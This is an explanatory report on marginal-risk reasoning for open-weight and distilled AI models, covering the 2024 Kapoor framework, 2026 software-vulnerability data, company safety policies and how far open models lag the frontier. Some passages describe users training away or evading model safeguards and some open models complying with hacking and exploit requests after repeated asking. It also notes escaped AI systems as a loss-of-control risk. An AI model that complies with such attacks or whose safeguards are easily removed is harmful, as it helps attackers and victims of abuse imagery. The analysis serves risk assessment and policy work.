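# Marginal-risk arguments about open and distilled AI models

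## The 2024 framework for judging the added risk of open models

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI model adds compared with a stated baseline, such as a world with search engines but without the model. Arguments about it usually concern whether to publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has the weights can run and modify the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while people can use a closed model only through its developer's service or an authorised host. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time. Some of these are unreleased, so anyone comparing a model with the frontier has to specify whether they are counted.

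Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, called the teacher. It requires only the teacher's outputs, so the teacher can be open or closed. The resulting model is often much smaller. A very large model needs servers with many specialised chips, which few people own, whereas a small one may run on a laptop. If someone publishes the smaller model's weights, people who could not run the teacher can run that model at home, unobserved. The smaller model is usually weaker, and the danger it adds depends on which of the teacher's abilities it keeps.

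### Five properties and six steps

By early 2024 governments were deciding how to treat open models. A US executive order had required the Department of Commerce to report on their benefits and risks, and the European Union's AI Act exempted them from some of its requirements. That February, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for settling the dispute over their risks. Its 25 authors came mostly from universities and non-profit groups, with a few from companies that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. The conference version, *Position* (2024), appeared in July.

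In the framework, a foundation model is a general-purpose model that others adapt to many tasks, and an open one has widely available weights. The developer need not release the training data or code, and the licence may forbid some uses. Five properties set open models apart from closed ones. More people can get them, because restrictions on who may download the weights are hard to enforce. Meta offered its first LLaMA model in 2023 only to researchers who accepted a licence, and the weights soon leaked. Users can customise open models far more freely, including by training away the safety behaviour the developer put in. Users can run them on their own machines without sending data to anyone. The developer cannot take a model back once copies exist. The developer also cannot, by default, see or moderate how people use it, although companies that host open models for others could do some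 of this.

The same properties produce the benefits. A hospital can run an open model without handing over patient records, and a researcher can repeat an experiment on a model that no company can retire. The authors add caveats, for instance that studying where a model's biases come from requires the training data as well as the weights.

The framework assesses the additional danger that open models pose to society, compared with earlier technology, closed models or some other reference point. It has six steps, adapted from threat modelling, a routine exercise in computer security.

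1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and specifies who that someone is and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a state agency need separate treatment.
2. Existing risk. How much harm of this kind occurs already, without open models?
3. Existing defences. What do spam filters, laws, police forces and platforms do about it today, and how well do they cope?
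4. Evidence of marginal risk. What does an open model add to that situation? It may only duplicate information that is on Wikipedia, or it may enable something new or overwhelm a defence that used to work.
5. Ease of defence. Defenders react to new threats, sometimes with the help of the same models. How much of the increase could they absorb?
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst states what the conclusion takes for granted, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

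The framework gives no formula, but the added risk is in effect the expected harm with the open model, after defenders have responded, minus the expected harm under the baseline. Much of the earlier debate concerned only the first quantity. A demonstration that an open model can write a convincing fraudulent email, for example, does not establish the added risk without data on how many such emails people already send and how many of them filters catch.

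### Seven studies of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues then took one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked it against the six steps. They judged six of the seven studies incomplete.

The exception was a 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff. They measured a baseline, finding that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined. They traced most of the generated images to Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and noted that users had disabled its watermarking. They also reviewed the available defences and the weaknesses of each.

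The other six had different gaps. Hazell's 2023 paper on spear phishing (fraudulent emails written for a particular victim) was clear about the attacker but did not examine the protections in email services and operating systems. Musser, writing on disinformation the same year, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. He left out the cost of distributing it through fake accounts that platforms try to detect, which Kapoor and colleagues think is likely to be far higher than the cost of writing. Seger and colleagues described AI-written malware in broad terms, without comparing open models with closed ones or with what an attacker can find online. Lakatos counted tens of millions of visitors to sites that produce fake nude images, but did not compare the sites with Photoshop. Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 paper on voice-cloning scams addressed every step, but several only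 in part.

The biosecurity study was the most contentious. Gopal and colleagues argued in 2023 that open language models could help untrained people obtain pandemic pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues objected that the paper did not compare the models' help with information already on the internet. They cited two experiments from January 2024, one by the RAND Corporation and one by OpenAI, in which access to a language model gave no significant advantage over internet access alone. Those experiments are now almost three years old and used even older models, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

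The authors note that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it does not by itself show that open models increase the risk. A missing comparison is also not evidence that the risk is small. The review covers only one study for each kind of misuse, which is too few to represent a whole literature, and the authors scored each study on its comparison with closed models or older technology whether or not it had attempted one. The review does show that people were citing these studies in a policy argument that most of the studies were not designed to settle.

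### Two worked examples

To demonstrate the method, the authors applied it to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite verdicts.

Automated vulnerability detection is the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers had tools for this long before language models, including fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it fails. Attackers also have a standing advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. Defenders layer their protections so that a single flaw does not expose everything, and they pay bounties to people who report flaws. In early 2024 the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open model.

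They also did not find closed models clearly safer in this respect. Security teams routinely search code for flaws, so a company that monitors its users cannot easily tell attackers from defenders. To illustrate, the authors gave the same flawed code to ChatGPT and to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and both spotted the unsafe memory operation, though a single example is weak evidence. Google was already using language models for defence, to extend its fuzzing and explain malware. The authors concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best detection tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

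Under the framework, open models did add risk in the case of sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older face-swapping methods. But a user could fine-tune an open image model, meaning train it a little further, to depict a specific person, then share the result so that others with no skill could make such images too. Developers of closed models can refuse these requests, whereas users of Stable Diffusion easily got around its developer's filters. By early 2024 there were documented victims, including teenage girls in Spain.

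Defence seemed difficult, for a reason that applies directly to small distilled models. Many prominent image models could run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so the authors considered it generally infeasible to stop them from spreading. They thought it more practical to target models tailored for abuse and the distribution of the images on large platforms, though encrypted and anonymous channels would remain out of reach. Even perfect safeguards on future models would not affect copies already in circulation. The authors concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and that no good defence was in sight.

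The software verdict was more likely to become outdated because it rests on an absence of evidence and on assumptions about the future, while the second case rests on recorded harm to people.

### The software verdict in 2026

The assumption about access has since been tested almost directly. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started Project Glasswing, which gives partners in industry and open-source software access to its Mythos model so that they can find flaws in critical programs (Cornelißen 2026, *Glasswing*). These defenders got a leading tool early because a closed developer decided to give it to them. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

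Discovery of software flaws has surged more widely. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the public catalogue of these flaws had passed 100,000 new entries, known as CVEs, for 2026 by mid-November. Trend Micro puts the total for all of 2025 at 48,185.

Attackers exploit only a small share of published software flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. This was equal to 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI assistance, so AI-found flaws were no more dangerous on average than the rest.

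The percentage fell because the number of published flaws grew by 45% over the previous half-year, while the number of newly exploited ones grew by 10%. Companies running vulnerable software care about the number exploited, which still rose. Google's threat researchers used a narrower count and found a steeper rise. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported 141 flaws that were both newly disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Attackers may also be getting faster. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of exploitation dropped from 120 days to 80, although the number exploited within the first month held steady at about 200. Exploitation often comes months or years after publication, as Garrity points out, so the final share for this year's flaws will be higher than the current one.

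The defenders' advantage weakens when flaws have to be repaired. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The count on 2 November was as follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
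| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Most candidates have not reached anyone who could fix them because human review is the slowest stage. Maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws they know about, up from 6% (97 of 1,596) on 22 May, according to dashboard text that Openwall (2026) preserved. But the backlog of reported, unpatched flaws roughly tripled over the same period, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

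VulnCheck is more pessimistic. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixes at 217, with only 15 added since September. The figure comes from Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a list of individual findings, which does not match the dashboard. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already noticed the mismatch in the late-summer data, when the ledger listed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. Over the two months in which the ledger gained 15 fixes, the dashboard gained 208. Comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates is also unfair, because nobody had told the maintainers about most of the candidates. Cornelißen checked the review against Anthropic's numbers and concluded that part of the criticism holds and part rests on a misreading. Cornelißen also noted that the public count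 omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft make in their own products.

Some of the criticism is harder to dismiss. Among findings with both ratings available in September, Claude had rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Large numbers of overrated reports take up maintainers' scarce time. Even on Anthropic's more favourable count, about seven in eight reported flaws remain unpatched.

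An unpatched flaw is a problem if others can find it too, and there is some evidence that they do. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it. If an open model gains comparable ability before the backlog is cleared, attackers could use it to rediscover some of those flaws without any company monitoring them. In April, Francis deSouza of Google predicted in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026) that AI would eventually make code harder to exploit, but that a period of serious risk would come first.

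Attackers may not need to find flaws themselves. Google's researchers think attackers may be using language models to compare a program before and after a patch and work out what the patch fixed, then attacking anyone who has not installed it. Early in 2026, an AI agent from Hacktron AI discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven days. Studying a patch is probably easier than finding an unknown flaw. If so, models well behind the frontier could be good enough for attackers, and defenders' better tools would protect them less than was assumed in the 2024 analysis.

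Attackers appear to have used AI for the harder task at least once. In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, which Google believes the group developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the exploit bypassed two-factor login in a web-based administration tool, and the attackers' mistakes probably spoiled their planned mass attack. This case does not provide the evidence Kapoor and colleagues were looking for, which was successful use of an open model. VulnCheck's counts cannot provide it either, because they record which flaws attackers exploited, not which tools they used.

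On balance, the 2024 verdict looks reasonable for its date but considerably less secure now. The 2026 figures don't demonstrate a large marginal risk from open models in this area. But the verdict rested on the assumptions that defenders would have access to the tools and would use them, and both have held only in part. Some defenders have access because one company chose to provide it, and while well-staffed vendors patch quickly, many open-source projects do not. How much risk an open model adds depends on whether it is released before the flaws are patched.

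### Limits that the authors state

Kapoor and colleagues do not present the six steps as a complete guide to release decisions. The method gives no way to weigh the benefits of publishing a model against the risks, and it leaves out the downsides of keeping a model closed. Someone could complete all six steps, find a moderate marginal risk, and still not know whether to publish. The method also covers only known kinds of misuse. It can show that several parties need to act together, as image-model developers and social media platforms would have to against abusive images, but it cannot make them do so.

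The paper recommends that policymakers fund research, and consider further intervention once a kind of misuse is better understood and its marginal risk proves significant. This puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It is also in tension with one of the five properties the paper attributes to open models, which is that no one can recall published weights. Evidence that arrives after a release can therefore only inform later decisions, as the paper's own example of images made without consent shows.

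The paper does not discuss distillation. Its steps would apply to distilled models without much trouble, but its five properties would apply only in part. A developer that keeps a distilled model's weights private can still monitor and withdraw the model. A distilled model with published weights has all five properties, and its small size makes local use even easier.

The framework's largest omission is loss of control, meaning AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop. The omission is deliberate. The framework defines marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, and a footnote excludes "speculative AI takeover scenarios, which we do not consider here." A finding that open models add little risk from phishing or software flaws therefore has no bearing on loss of control.

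## The baseline against which added risk is measured

In the fourth of the 2024 framework's six steps, the analyst assesses what risk an open model adds to the existing situation. Kapoor and colleagues let the analyst choose that situation, and the choice can determine the conclusion. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) describes two options. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used.

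Suppose a company wants to publish a model that makes some kind of attack much easier, and an equally capable open model came out last month. The new model adds a great deal of risk compared with the technology of 2023, but almost none compared with last month's model. Both answers are correct, because the first comparison shows how much danger models of this kind bring and the second shows what changes if this company publishes today.

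A post-AI baseline changes with every release. If eight hypothetical open models each raise the risk by 10%, starting from 100 units, the first release takes it to 110, the second to 121 and the eighth to about 214. A regulator who forbids any release that adds more than 15% to the current level would approve all eight, whereas one who caps the total at 50% above its starting level would stop the fifth, which takes it from 146 to 161. Developers could make each step look smaller by releasing more often, because sixteen releases that each add a little under 5% reach the same total.

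The example assumes that defences stay the same. If defenders offset each increase in risk before the next release, the total would not climb. The arithmetic is therefore not evidence that real releases have doubled any risk, but a rule applied to each release separately would not detect the doubling if it happened. Chen and Alaga raise this concern, and recommend that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

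A fixed baseline has the opposite defect. If a ninth company publishes a copy of the eighth model, a comparison with the starting level attributes the whole 114% increase to the copy, although blocking it would protect nobody. The post-AI comparison avoids this error because it isolates what one decision changes. It is also easier to carry out, because researchers can give two models the same test, whereas nobody has good data on the absolute probability of catastrophes, which are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) accept this argument and call measuring marginal risk sensible in general. Their objections concern one baseline, a competitor's model.

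### A small model distilled from a public one

A laptop-sized model distilled from a large open model may add risk even though it can do nothing that the large model cannot, because many people who can download the large model cannot run it. Comparing only the two models' abilities would not reveal this risk.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse the large model if they could, but only 50 have the servers to run it. If each of those 50 does one unit of harm, the total is 50 units. The small model keeps 60% of the harmful ability, and all 1,000 people can run it. The other 950 then add 0.6 units each, or 570 units, more than eleven times the harm done with the large model.

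The result depends on both assumptions. Distillation may lose the one skill the harm requires, and then the small model adds nothing, however many laptops run it. A commercial host may also already offer the large model to the public with few checks. If 800 of the 950 people could misuse it that way, only 150 gain anything from the small model, and its addition falls to 90 units, compared with 850 from the large model. If the host monitored its customers, it would stop some of the 800, and the addition would be larger than 90. The addition would be smaller if a similar laptop model were already available.

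A pre-AI baseline would show the danger, but analysts could not use it to separate the small model's contribution from its teacher's. They can do so with a post-AI baseline, which includes existing AI models, provided that it counts only the models available to the people in question. An analyst therefore has to record who can run each existing model, on what equipment and under whose supervision, as well as how it scores on tests.

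### OpenAI's comparison for its own open models

OpenAI relied mainly on test scores when it released its gpt-oss open models in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger of the two models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released version of a model refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of what attackers could turn it into. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch.

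Wallace and colleagues compared the modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with leading open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On average it performed below o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger threshold. In biology it matched or slightly outperformed the best open models. In cybersecurity the extra training made little difference. The researchers judged the added risk to be small, and the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

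This test was more demanding than a check of refusals, and some of its flaws make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. Using o3 as a baseline, however, makes gpt-oss look less dangerous. In biology, they tested a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what attackers might get by evading its safeguards. Real users of o3 faced those safeguards, whereas an open model's safeguards can be removed by anyone who uses it.

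Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they counted only test scores and left out factors such as how easy a model is to run or fine-tune. The distilled model in the example above is dangerous because it is easy to use, so their method could pass such a model without examining the main reason for concern. They also warn that a series of open releases could push the frontier to high or critical levels without any single large jump, so they say developers should also consider absolute risk.

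Outsiders could only partly check the assessment of absolute risk. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published review. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for "High" biological capability in advance, but did not share them. The review did not cover whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It also left out better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes its own version. That version could be riskier than any model OpenAI tested.

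The baseline has risen considerably since then. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as only a few months behind leading closed models in capability but far behind them in safety. An open release that would have stood out in August 2025 could look unremarkable beside GLM-5.2.

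### A competitor's model as the baseline

Companies with closed models also consider what others have released when deciding how strong their own safeguards need to be. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models.

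The wording varied. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed a similar step on the grounds that the company's own contribution to the risk would be small, but the company promised to press the US government for regulation if it took that step. Microsoft's risk assessment considered several factors, including how much a model helps beyond existing tools such as open models. Amazon's language was vaguer and may not have covered other models.

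Meta set the most permissive test. A model reached Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, the test would exclude two equivalent models published by different companies on the same day, because the scenario could occur with the other model if either one were missing. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the test in practice.

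Williams and colleagues give three conditions that would have to hold for a company to add no risk of deliberate misuse by matching a rival's weaker safeguards, if the two models are equally capable.

- Awareness: people who intend harm know that the rival's model exists and can help them. Otherwise they may stay with a better-known model, and weakening its safeguards helps them.
- Low switching costs: they can move to the rival's model without much trouble. Moving from a closed model to an open one may require hardware and technical skill.
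- No complementarities: using both models gives them no advantage over using one. This often fails, because models have different strengths.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The company also has to assess the rival's model and safeguards from outside, which is hard when it struggles to assess its own. Anthropic, for example, was still working out whether Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections when it released the model with them in May 2025. That uncertainty led to more caution, but a company that overestimates a rival's abilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards would have a reason to be less cautious.

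Even if all three conditions held, the argument would apply only to misuse. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one that works, so a second adds little risk once the first is available. The risk of accidents, however, depends on how many people use each model. A company that weakens its chatbot's safeguards makes it more likely to give bad medical advice or encourage a suicidal user, whatever the company's rivals have done.

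With loss of control, every additional system is another chance of failure. If each system has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two independent systems escapes is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems might exchange code or strategies, which would make them harder to contain than the sum of their individual risks suggests.

### Company policies in 2026

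Anthropic has since given the comparison a larger role and attached more conditions to it. Its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations unless other developers do too. It reasons that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

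In return, Anthropic must report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, even where its contribution is small. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it must also publish a comparison with competitors, an account of the benefits and a record of its efforts to obtain regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

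These duties make the argument visible, but they don't limit how much risk it can justify. Anthropic defines a marginal analysis as one that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" is contestable, because other developers' risks are fixed only if those developers would behave the same way whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic promises to delay when it has a clear lead on highly capable models, or when all relevant competitors have strong protections that it has not yet matched. It makes no such promise when a competitor is careless, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

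The same policy defines its danger threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons by what a model makes possible compared with a world that has only the best models of 2023. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets new legal requirements, has a biological threshold that measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. A fixed date suits this purpose because an ability still counts as dangerous after several companies have it. Competitors can then affect what a company does about a danger without affecting whether the company recognises it.

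OpenAI's competitor clause is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. That framework was still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and called for stronger safeguards. But OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the clause may not survive in its 2025 form. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making a structured argument about risk before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Such an argument has to address the danger of the system itself, which a comparison with rivals can leave out.

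### How much risk the last developer adds

The AI researcher David Scott Krueger rejects this use of marginal risk altogether. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he compares AI companies to a virus laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. He argues that finding another laboratory equally careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. He also calls the reasoning anti-cooperative, because developers should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable systems.

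His analogy is less clear-cut than it looks. Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity researchers sometimes argue that if many laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, and frontier AI developers do not face comparable oversight. The comparison therefore supports marginal reasoning mainly where someone else controls the total risk.

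One of Krueger's practical objections is that small increases in risk add up. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, it rises by about 10%, and a company can make any increase look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps without slowing down overall. He also argued that, with three to ten frontier developers, each one's share of the risk should be a third to a tenth of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, dividing it by ten would probably not make it acceptable.

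A commenter replied that the division was wrong and gave a simple model. In it, each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough that it doesn't. All are equally likely to build one first. Only the first such system matters, because a well-aligned one would prevent dangerous ones from arising later. With three developers, the chance that at least one builds the system is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Multiplying by the 90% chance that the first system is misaligned gives an 89.28% chance that everyone is killed. The same calculation gives 72% for one developer and 86.4% for two, so most of the risk is already present with a single developer.

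| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of doom | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total, because removing one developer changes little when the others could each cause the same catastrophe. Krueger conceded that his division was too simple and said he would edit the post. He pointed out that it works better when the risks are small. If each of three developers independently carried a 1% risk, the total would be 2.97%, and the last would add 0.98 points, almost exactly a third.

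In the commenter's model, a developer can add little risk to a situation that is still terrible, as the commenter also said. Any of the three developers could claim to be the last one, and each would be right that leaving alone would lower the risk by only 2.88 points. Those three reductions add up to 8.64 points, but if all three developers stopped together, the risk would fall by 89.28 points. If each company does its own marginal analysis, it therefore leaves out most of what they could achieve by agreement. The commenter acknowledged this, and also that with more developers, someone is more likely to break an agreement.

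Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who works in five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some legal systems nonetheless hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they caused together.

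The model also treats all developers as equally careful. If the third has a 50% chance of aligning its system, instead of 10%, and everything else stays the same, the chance of doom with three developers is about 76%, ten points lower than with two. Another commenter told Krueger that this is closer to how people at AI companies justify their work. They believe that their participation improves the odds, which is a stronger claim than that it adds little risk. The stronger claim holds in the model only because the careful developer has a fair chance of finishing first, its entry does not make the others hurry, and a safe system can stop the dangerous ones that would follow.

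## How a short lag affects safety plans that rely on a lead

Many real safety plans, like the careful developer's in that model, rely on a lead. A careful company or country stays ahead and uses the time for safety research or defence. How much time it has depends on the lag, which is how long a follower takes to reach a level that the frontier has already reached. In *Import AI 465*, a July 2026 issue of his newsletter, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that most thinking about AI policy assumes a small number of developers whose services someone can control. He thinks publishing the weights of a model as strong as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, would change this completely.

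### Measurements of the lag

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag the frontier in hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others requiring an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

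AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably slightly underestimated their capabilities.

The research group Epoch AI got a similar result with a different model, GLM-5.3. According to its findings page, *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3's October score on an index of cyber tests matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. The lag in general ability is shorter. Epoch AI put it at three months on average in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026.

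The most recent figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights 29 days earlier, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

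Part of the spread comes from testing different skills, and the skill that lags most varies by model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) matched GLM-5.2 with a February model on cyber skills but with a December 2025 model overall. Kimi K3 shows the reverse pattern. It was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index at release, but The Decoder reported that it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin in AISI and CAISI tests on flaws in the Chrome browser.

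The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, a post by the team behind a test called WeirdML, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applied to Raschka's index, 93 days would become about six months. The post also says private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, some of which run them badly.

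All these comparisons use released models. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka notes, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer.

### Distillation and small models

The followers have far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. The essay considers three ways followers could make up the difference. They could invent better methods, but richer labs can run more experiments and hire more of the best researchers. They could copy the leaders' methods, but leaders copy too, and a new training run takes months. The third way, distillation, favours followers more clearly because a leader has no stronger model to learn from.

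Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. The savings can be larger for a single narrow skill. Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) were enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But followers still have to do a lot of their own reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Distilled models may also do well mainly on the benchmarks their developers had in mind. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws.

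Epoch's estimate is in units of computing, so it doesn't show how many months longer the lag would be without distillation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier, but not level with it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping others from distilling its models, and Amodei did not estimate the gap without distillation either. Still, in both accounts distillation is a substantial part of the catching up, but not all of it.

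Small models that run on ordinary hardware have a longer lag. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. That finding is now over a year old and concerns general performance, but a smaller model can retain individual skills much better or worse than the average, as the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and three smaller models distilled from it show.

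| Model | AIME (hard competition maths) | MATH (easier competition maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model, which can run on a laptop, scored 95% as high as its teacher on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA. An average lag is therefore a poor guide to the danger of small models. Misuse that needs one narrow skill might be possible on a laptop well within a year, while misuse that needs broad scientific knowledge might take longer.

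### Why a lead may provide only a delay

The argument against relying on a lead has four premises.

1. The leader's plan needs a period in which nobody careless has the abilities it is preparing for.
2. Followers reach each level of ability after the lag.
3. Some followers publish their weights without equal safeguards, and they cannot recall them.
4. A model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how it ranks against newer models.

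If all four hold, the leader can delay the public arrival of a dangerous ability but cannot prevent it, and the whole plan has to fit within the lag. Unlike a comparison with a post-AI baseline, this argument concerns how dangerous the world becomes, regardless of who adds the last increment.

The premise that followers will keep up is a projection from past measurements. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The premise also holds only if someone keeps publishing strong models, and Epoch notes that Meta and Alibaba have shown signs of moving towards closed releases.

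The evidence on safeguards is better. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without resistance. GLM-5.2 assisted with exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did, but it seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open models. Weaker safeguards can also help defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after US models declined to help because of their guardrails.

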